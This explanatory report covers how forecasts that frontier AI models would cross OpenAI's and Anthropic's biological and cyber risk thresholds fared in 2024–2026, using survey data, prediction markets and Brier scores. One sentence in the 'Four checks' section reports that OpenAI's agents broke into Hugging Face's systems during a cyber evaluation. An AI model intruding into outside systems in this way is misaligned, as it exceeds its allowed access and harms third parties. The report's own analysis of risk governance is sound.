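# How outside predictions that frontier AI models would cross risk thresholds fared, 2024 to 2026

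## What are risk thresholds, and when does a prediction about one come true?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Since 2023, two of the companies that build them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published policies on the severe harm their models might one day make possible. Each policy contains risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon.

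The company tests each major new model and then publishes a ruling on whether the model has reached a threshold, normally in the system card, a report on test results released with the model. After a below-threshold ruling, the company can release the model without the extra safeguards, so it has a commercial stake in its own decision.

From 2024 to 2026, forecasters, researchers and watchdog groups predicted that coming models would cross particular thresholds, or disputed findings that a model had not crossed one. These claims are hard to check because the thresholds are verbal descriptions that leave a lot of room for interpretation, and both companies have rewritten theirs. A company can also treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold without having determined that it did.

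### OpenAI's thresholds: High and Critical

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that, under that version, the company had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025 and has only two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

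The definitions for biology and cybersecurity, slightly shortened, are these.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, carries out the whole making of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. |
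| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. | The model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits for them unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. |
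| What follows | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development. | Safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified what these must be, it halts further development. |

A "novice" here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, such as a biology graduate, which excludes most of the public. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from using a model. OpenAI measures it against a 2021 baseline, before modern chatbots, so a model can cross the High threshold in biology even if a rival's model already offers the same help. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a "zero-day" exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

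OpenAI has a third pair of thresholds for AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research.

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or expert attacks on the model. It then recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, so two careful people could reach different rulings from the same test scores.

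### Anthropic's thresholds: ASL-3, CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its best-known term is ASL, short for AI Safety Level. In the first version, from September 2023, an ASL could describe either a model or a set of safeguards, but since October 2024 it has described only the safeguards. Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because a model might help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), access controls for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and security measures against theft of the model. Saying that a model "reached ASL-3" is therefore imprecise. The model reached a capability threshold, or Anthropic could not rule out that it had, and Anthropic then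 applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 covers weapons that already exist in some form. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, where the weapons could do catastrophic damage.
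- CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is close to OpenAI's High threshold in biology. CB-2 has no exact equivalent at OpenAI, because it depends on whether the model can replace an expert, while OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on whether the model can help an expert make something new. A prediction about one company's threshold therefore can't be applied to the other's without some argument.

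Anthropic also has an AI research threshold, for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research, and changed its definition during 2026. Its 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, so a prediction that a Claude model would cross an Anthropic cyber threshold in late 2026 could not come true. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out the missing threshold in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and noted that cyber remains a core test at both OpenAI and Google.

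At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve. The consequences of a ruling have changed. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic undertook not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and declined to commit to the recommendations while competitors ignore them. Once a model passes CB-1, Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Once a model passes CB-2, it promises to extend those protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on early detection of the weapons that threshold covers. Mowshowitz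 objected that the company now only has to make a "strong argument" for safety, and judges for itself whether that argument is strong.

### When the definitions changed

The threshold that a 2024 prediction refers to had often been reworded or removed by the time anyone could check the prediction. The following revisions matter most for dating a claim.

| Date | Policy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
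| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | First version |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, version 1 | First version |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Anthropic must make a positive case that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Only High and Critical remain; persuasion dropped |
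| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Complete rewrite |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | AI research threshold reworded |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | CB-2 redefined |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI research threshold reworded again |

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a companion document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August, OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework itself. It decided to do so because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds it had imagined years earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety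 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Findings and precautionary rulings

A company can treat a model as over a threshold either because it finds that the model has the capability in question or because it decides that it can't rule the capability out. In the second case, the company makes a precautionary ruling and applies the stronger safeguards anyway.

OpenAI made a precautionary ruling about its Astra model, then a finding 25 days later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that view the night before, based on a few days of test results, and was still testing. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. By then, experts had watched Astra discover previously unknown flaws in a hardened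 browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

Most first crossings have been precautionary. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, but it had not established that it had. OpenAI has described a model it released in February 2026 as the first that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. Other crossings have been reported as findings. In its November 2026 system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that does.

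One of several reasons companies lean towards precaution is that a model's failure on a test is hard to interpret. A model that completes a dangerous task has the capability, but one that fails may only have lacked the right instructions or tools. A model that scores just under a threshold may well be over it, so OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model could do in the world.

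Whether a model counts as having crossed a threshold also depends on the burden of proof. Before October 2024, Anthropic used tests that it had specified in advance. Since then, its staff have had to make a positive case that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold. If that case becomes doubtful, the model counts as having crossed the threshold, even if nobody has shown that it has the dangerous capability. Under this kind of rule, a company will rule that a model has crossed a threshold as a precaution before anyone shows that it has the capability, if anyone ever does.

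The biology threshold is also hard to test because it depends on whether novices could make a weapon, and nobody can run that experiment. OpenAI instead asks the model for information on five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. Good answers suggest that a novice would get further with the model's help, but a novice also needs materials, manual skill and patience. Studies with real people and harmless organisms come closer to that experiment, but they take far longer than automated tests. A company that wants to release a model next month will often find it quicker to add the safeguards than to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, work on the safeguards starts before any formal ruling if a model looks likely to cross.

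A precautionary ruling therefore shows that the company has raised its safeguards, but not that the model can do what the threshold describes. Some models that companies have treated as over a threshold may in fact be below it. Whether a forecast comes true can therefore depend heavily on its wording. With a deadline of 31 August 2026, the forecast "OpenAI will say that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in one of its models" would have come true more than three weeks early. The forecast "OpenAI will find that one of its models is Critical in cyber" would have failed, because that finding came a day after the deadline.

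### "It is over" and "you have not shown it is under"

People who dispute a ruling that a model is below a threshold can mean that the model is above the threshold, or only that the company's evidence does not show it to be below. Critics often made only the second, weaker claim, but the two are easy to confuse in a heated exchange.

Demonstrating the capability would prove the claim that a model has crossed a risk threshold. The claim that the evidence falls short is about the company's reasoning, and a critic could support it by showing, for instance, that the tests were too easy, that the testers gave the model poor tools, or that a high score went unexplained. That critic is right even if the model later turns out to be harmless, just as an auditor can be right to reject a solvent firm's accounts. But if a stronger model crosses the threshold a year later, a critic who only complained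 about missing evidence has not predicted the crossing and should get no credit for it.

When a company announces as a precaution that it cannot rule out a capability, it fully concedes the weaker claim about that model but neither confirms nor denies the stronger one.

Some remarks by outsiders are not claims of either kind. When Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, he doubted that it deserved the Critical level in biology but was not confident that it didn't. He was reporting uncertainty, so his remark can't be scored as right or wrong.

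### Four checks

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether an outside claim was right.

The first evidence to consider is the developer's own ruling on the model. That ruling settles a forecast about what the company will announce. When someone disputes the ruling, it helps settle the dispute only if the company changes its mind, as OpenAI did when it moved from "cannot rule out" to a finding on Astra.

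The next evidence to consider is how the company ruled on later models, and how long those rulings took. Suppose a critic says that a model released in March is over a threshold, and the company rules that the model it releases in May is over. This shows that the critic was at least close, but it doesn't prove the critic right about the March model, since the May model may be much stronger. If the ruling comes two years and eight models later, the early claim looks poor.

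Outside groups also run their own tests. SecureBio, which studies biological risk, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. That variant matters because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. This is useful evidence on the trend from one model to the next, but it cannot show whether the model is above or below a threshold that concerns what novices could achieve. Other outside work bears on thresholds even less directly. In November 2026 OpenAI let four research groups begin assessments of alignment, safeguards and monitoring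 inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, so a success counts for more than a failure. If an outside group gets a model to do what the threshold describes, that outweighs the developer's finding that the model is below the threshold. But a failed attempt by an outside group doesn't overturn a developer's finding that the model is above it.

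The last kind of evidence is events in the world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. An event like this is evidence of what models can do outside a planned test. The absence of such events is weaker evidence that models lack a capability, because safeguards exist to prevent attacks, attackers hide their methods, and a capability can exist long before anyone misuses it. For example, the fact that no one has carried out a biological attack with a chatbot's help is only weak evidence that a chatbot couldn't help.

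### Four verdicts

On these checks, a claim can end in one of four places.

- Borne out. The model or the date that the person named turned out as they said, on the developer's ruling or on strong evidence from outside.
- Right about the threshold but early or wrong about the model. Nobody has shown that the model in question was over, but the same developer later ruled that another model was.
- Not borne out. The deadline passed without a crossing, or good later evidence put the model under the line.
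- Cannot be decided. The claim was too vague, the threshold changed or disappeared, the evidence is secret, or the deadline is still to come.

A precautionary ruling confirms a forecast that a company would treat a model as over a threshold. It does not confirm a claim that the model really was over the threshold, which stays undecided without other evidence. A complaint about the quality of the evidence should be judged on what the company knew and published at the time, so a later crossing by a stronger model does not change the verdict.

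The second verdict, "early", is the easiest to abuse. It can describe a prediction that was off by two months or by three years, and someone who predicts every spring that the next model will cross a threshold is bound to be early several times and then correct. The verdict means little without the length of the delay.

### Three traps

A hypothetical newsletter writer, Dana, warns in January 2025 that "AI will soon be able to help people make novel biological weapons." She doesn't name a company, model, threshold or date.

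Dana's prediction can hardly fail, because models improve with each release and any steady improvement will eventually pass a fixed line. Suppose each new frontier model has a one in ten chance of crossing. The chance that at least one of the next ten crosses is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and for the next thirty it is about 96%. When a crossing comes, it will be almost no evidence of Dana's judgment, because someone who knew nothing about biology could have made the same prediction. A version that could have failed would be far more informative, such as "By the end of 2026 Anthropic will rule that a Claude model has crossed its threshold for novel weapons."

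Now suppose that Dana did write that sentence, in March 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), then in force, set the threshold at a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed this to a model that could replace scarce experts, with weapons that needed only to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The change lowered the level of harm required but probably raised the contribution required from the model, since replacing an expert is more than helping a team that already has one. A prediction is judged by the definition in force on the day it was made, so if Anthropic rules in the autumn that a model is over the new threshold, Dana is right only if the model also meets the March wording. If nobody can tell whether it does,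 the verdict is that her prediction cannot be decided.

Sometimes a company removes a threshold altogether. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which covered content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The removal left no one to rule on forecasts that a model would cross the threshold, because only OpenAI would have done so.

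Finally, people remember correct predictions better than wrong ones. If Dana issues twelve dated warnings over two years and two come true, her readers will share those two and forget the other ten, so she will seem unusually good at forecasting. The same thing happens across a group. If fifty writers each make one bold guess, a few will be right by luck, and people will quote those few afterwards. People who predict that nothing will happen benefit from a milder form of this effect. Most releases cross no new threshold, so a writer who says "not this one" every time will build up an excellent record while missing every crossing. The remedy is to collect the predictions before looking at the outcomes and to count all of them. Forecasts that gave probabilities can also be graded with the Brier score, a standard measure that averages the squared difference between each stated probability and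 the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

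## How accurate were forecasters who gave probabilities?

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, several hundred people gave probabilities for OpenAI's next rulings in an online survey called AI 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional.

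Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results after the year ended. The organisers had found most respondents through the social network X and AI Digest's newsletter, so the sample was not random. About 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Such views might lead people to expect dangerous models too soon.

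### Four questions about OpenAI's ratings

The survey used the ratings in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which were Low, Medium, High and Critical. For each of four categories, the organisers asked whether OpenAI would report a higher "pre-mitigation" rating by 31 December 2025. This rating describes a model before OpenAI adds safeguards. One category covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

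| Category | Rating at the start | Rating in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High or higher | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

Only the CBRN and persuasion questions concerned a threshold that could hold up a release, since the first framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model still rated above Medium after safeguards. Of the two, only the CBRN question was resolved, and the median respondent had given the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

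The two published accounts of the survey disagree about the starting ratings. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that o1-preview, the OpenAI model that served as the baseline, had been rated Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. Epoch AI correctly lists it as Medium on CBRN and Low on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reproduces OpenAI's scorecard for the o1 models, which shows CBRN and persuasion at Medium and the other two categories at Low. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, also says OpenAI raised CBRN to Medium with o1-preview. If cybersecurity had already been at Medium, the question about it would have been settled before anyone responded. If CBRN had started at Low, the 30% forecast would have been for a jump of two levels, a much bolder forecast than respondents actually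 made.

Two of the answers came within weeks. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the survey closed, OpenAI (2025) rated o3-mini Medium on autonomy, the first of its models to get that rating. On 25 February, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model behind its web research tool became the first to get Medium on cybersecurity. The CBRN answer came on 17 July, the date of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers the first model the company treated as High in biology.

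These early dates are weak evidence that the respondents were also too cautious about cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI had given both ratings by the end of the first eight weeks of the year. If the chance is spread evenly over the year, 60% for the whole year means about 9% for those eight weeks. But the chance was probably not spread evenly, since OpenAI had announced its o3 model in December, while the survey was still open, and people could see that a release was close.

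### The Brier score, worked through

For a single question, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome. Scores range from 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right to 1 for one who was certain and wrong. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25, so a forecaster needs to score below that to have done better than someone who knew nothing.

For the three median forecasts that have outcomes, the sums are:

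- Medium on cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- High on CBRN: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- Medium on autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225

The average is 0.7725 ÷ 3 = 0.2575, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the CBRN question.

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void that question because OpenAI had replaced its framework in April, and the new version had a category for biological and chemical capabilities instead of the old CBRN category. By the time Epoch AI wrote its analysis, the answer had become Yes, which has a large effect on the score.

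| Decision on the CBRN question | Average Brier score of the medians |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.2575 |
| Void | 0.141 |
| No | 0.124 |

With the question void, the group did clearly better than chance. With a Yes, it did no better than a coin.

Resolving the question as Yes is probably fairer. Under the 2023 definition, a model was High if it let an expert develop a novel threat, or if it gave enough help for anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI's 2025 definition of High in biology and chemistry is close to the second criterion, so a model that meets it should normally meet the 2023 definition too. A stricter judge could object that OpenAI never gave any model the score named in the question, and that its first High ruling in biology was precautionary. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, but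 also entered his own forecasts. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Three questions are very few to judge accuracy by, even with the outcomes settled. If the medians had been exactly right, events like these would happen 60%, 30% and 65% of the time. The expected Brier score on each question would then be p(1 − p), which averages about 0.226 over the three, not far from the respondents' 0.2575. If the questions were also independent, all three would come out Yes about 12% of the time (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65), which is unusual but not astonishing.

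The three outcomes were also not independent. OpenAI made all three rulings, and closely related models led to them. These were o3-mini, ChatGPT agent (which OpenAI places in the same family as o3), and a research tool built on an early version of o3. If that family had been weaker, all three questions could easily have stayed at No. Because the outcomes were so closely linked, the chance of three Yeses could be as high as 30%, the probability of the least likely Yes. The survey is therefore closer to one observation than to three, and it can't show whether these people were good or bad at predicting rulings.

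A comparison with other forecasters doesn't help much, because scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, on ForecastBench, a test that uses different questions.

Some individuals may have done better than the median. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, registered her predictions on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. She later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she "did fine" on the OpenAI ratings. When she expected human-level machines does not seem to explain her rank, because across the whole group, respondents who expected them by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later.

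### Why the respondents were too low on biology

Many respondents argued that models would struggle to come up with truly novel biological threats, and Epoch AI's author thought they were right. But a model could also meet the 2023 definition by helping someone who had taken an introductory biology course make a known threat. The respondents also doubted that this would happen, and Epoch concluded that they had been wrong on this point.

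That conclusion slightly overstates the evidence. The respondents were wrong about what OpenAI would report, but because the ruling was precautionary, they may still have been right about the capability itself.

Another reason was that some respondents thought OpenAI would be slow to report higher risk because it had a commercial incentive not to. Epoch gave this reason less weight because the same argument applied to cybersecurity and autonomy, where the median respondent did expect a higher rating.

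Suspicion of the companies also contributed to the survey's clearest miss on a benchmark. The median forecast for the best Cybench score by the end of 2025 was 62%, but the actual best was 82%. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours per task. The 82% came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had reimplemented.

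Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two likely causes. Some people had noted that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies not to publicize high scores, because a good result on a hacking test would attract scrutiny.

The organisers had also given respondents an outdated starting point. They put the best score at 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

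The respondents were much closer on general ability. They forecast 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which measures machine-learning research skills, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, was too high, at 88% compared with a result of 80.9%. So their large error on Cybench did not come from misjudging how fast models were improving in general.

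Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. For Cybench, 70% of the ranges contained it, compared with 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Respondents were therefore somewhat overconfident about Cybench, which tests hacking, and slightly underconfident about the other two. Staff of the AI Futures Project who shared their names did well on Cybench compared with everyone else, and two of them finished 10th and 16th out of 413.

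### A study of biologists and superforecasters

The AI 2025 respondents were mostly young and worked in AI, but a study from the Forecasting Research Institute included specialists in biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about biological risks from language models. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

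The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of skill by early 2026. The median expert's first estimate was 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting laboratory work. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

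The participants also predicted when AI would reach each level. Most expected it to reach the virology level after 2030. By April 2025, months after they answered, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. The institute thought models had probably reached another level too, the one for long written questions about biological threats.

Both subject experts and people chosen for their forecasting skill were wrong about the timing by five years or more. This serious error is the strongest evidence that forecasters underestimated what models could do in biology. Epoch AI cited the study as agreeing with the AI 2025 result and described it as showing that experts had underestimated uplift. But the study showed only that experts underestimated a score on a knowledge test, and a high score may not mean that models help people in the lab.

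The risk figures are almost impossible to check. The chance that 2028 will pass without such an epidemic is 98.5% if the true risk is 1.5%, and 99.7% if it is 0.3%. One year without an epidemic therefore can't show which figure is right.

It is also unclear whether the experts should now move to 1.5%. They should if their forecast is taken literally, because the condition they named has come true. But they gave that figure when they believed the virology test was very hard for AI. That models passed it years early could mean that danger is closer, or that the test was easier than it looked and passing it means less. The study gives no way to choose between these interpretations.

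The participants were more hopeful about safeguards. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. Their median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' inner workings private and guarded against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

### Metaculus and Manifold

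Two public websites, Metaculus and Manifold, also took forecasts on these rulings. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities. Manifold users trade with play money, and the price of a Yes share serves as the group's probability. The forecasts in the table come from saved copies of the pages, so each forecast was made on or before the date given. The Brier scores count OpenAI's July 2025 ruling on biology as a Yes.

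| Question | Date | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports High on CBRN by end of 2025 (Metaculus) | 22 January 2025 | 6 | 27% | Yes | 0.53 |
| The same | 8 July 2025 | 9 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| OpenAI reports High on persuasion by end of 2025 (Metaculus) | 22 January 2025 | 8 | 40% | Category removed | None |
| A model is ASL-3 by end of 2024 (Manifold) | 30 November 2024 | 74 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
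| A model is ASL-3 by end of 2025 (Manifold) | 31 January 2025 | 49 | 53% | Yes | 0.22 |
| The same | 17 May 2025 | 53 | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |

The Metaculus questions came from the survey's organisers and had the same wording, so they are hardly a separate test. With six to nine forecasters, one person could change the result a lot. Still, the later Metaculus figure of 40% is surprisingly low, since OpenAI had warned in February that its models were close to the High threshold in biology.

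Other forecasts from that summer were no better. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025, and its one forecaster predicted that OpenAI would report High in biology in April 2026, about nine months too late. By 12 July, traders in Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* gave less than a 20% chance that the first would be the one about a student with an introductory course making a known weapon. The market's rules required its creator to be at least 90% confident that a model had met the definition, so a precautionary ruling would not have been enough to settle it.

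Traders did better on ASL-3, at least by the official result. In Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3*, they correctly gave a crossing little chance. For 2025, they began near even odds and had moved to 81% by 17 May, a few days before Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 question was also easier to satisfy than the CBRN one, because it covered any company's model and used the 2023 definition, which modest autonomous abilities were enough to meet.

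Mowshowitz had set up both of these yearly markets, and their rules left the result to his best judgment. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* resolved Yes on 23 May. Some traders objected because Anthropic had only failed to rule the capability out, and one argued that the market was about what a model could do rather than which safeguards its maker applied. Someone replied in the comments that a model that has to have ASL-3 precautions is an ASL-3 model.

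Two other market creators read the same announcement differently. In Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, one had asked whether Anthropic would announce "without hedging" that a system was ASL-3 in 2025, and 27 traders had put the chance at 72% by 12 April. After the May announcement, the creator planned to resolve the market as Yes, but held off when Manifold users pointed out Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

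The other market was about Anthropic's first clear disclosure that it had trained a model that qualified for ASL-3. Its creator didn't count Claude Opus 4 either. The market's Manifold page first showed a plan to settle it in November 2025, because Anthropic had written about Claude Opus 4.5 that it "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate". This is still a statement about safeguards, but the creator thought it was much clearer than the earlier ones.

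The traders who said 72% would score 0.08 under the reading that Mowshowitz used, and 0.52 if the hedge in Anthropic's announcement meant No.

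## Did critics see the biological threshold crossed before developers did?

The forecasters in these surveys were predicting what OpenAI would announce. Other outsiders responded to the announcements, and some thought the companies were underrating what their models could do in biology. The argument ran from September 2024, when OpenAI judged its o1 model to be below the threshold, to November 2025. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both put extra safeguards on their leading models. Most critics objected to the evidence behind a company's decision. The main paper to claim that models were already dangerous came out three weeks after Anthropic raised its safeguards.

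### o1 and the Medium rating

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024 and rated it Medium for CBRN weapons, up from Low for GPT-4o, its previous main model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had found that the o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the added risk limited because such experts already know a great deal and non-experts could not use the models the same way. A High rating, which applied to models that could help novices, would have delayed the release.

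The most prominent reactions accepted OpenAI's Medium rating for o1. A few days after the launch, William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said o1 was the first system to show "steps towards biological weapons risk" because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, which matched the definition of a Medium rating. His complaint was about later systems. He said OpenAI had repeatedly put release ahead of rigour, and he saw a real risk that it would miss dangerous capabilities in them. His warning is very hard to check, because OpenAI's ratings would not show a capability it had missed.

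Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, treated the Medium rating as a reason for regulation. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) linked his call for urgent rules to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to reduce the risk of their models helping to make biological weapons. The headline was much stronger than anything Bengio or OpenAI had said. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also repeated the rating without objection in AI Safety Newsletter's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*.

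Luca Righetti, who later co-wrote the survey of biologists and superforecasters, objected in an October 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI had ruled out a High rating for o1-preview, arguing that making a threat takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It was developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory to examine this, but released the model before the study finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti argued that these tests could support the ruling only if they were clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work and if o1-preview clearly failed them.

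| Test | What it asks | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure | 81% | About 79%, with internet search |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Supply details that people in the field know but papers leave out | 69% | Not published |
| Cloning Scenarios | Work out the result of a multi-step DNA experiment | 39% | 60%, with specialist software |

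Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between o1-preview and the experts. Righetti doubted that this test had much to do with weapons, since its makers built it to measure help for professional biologists doing new research. The experts had also used DNA software that o1-preview lacked. This may not have mattered much, because several models' scores on the test did not clearly improve when the US AI Safety Institute gave them such software.

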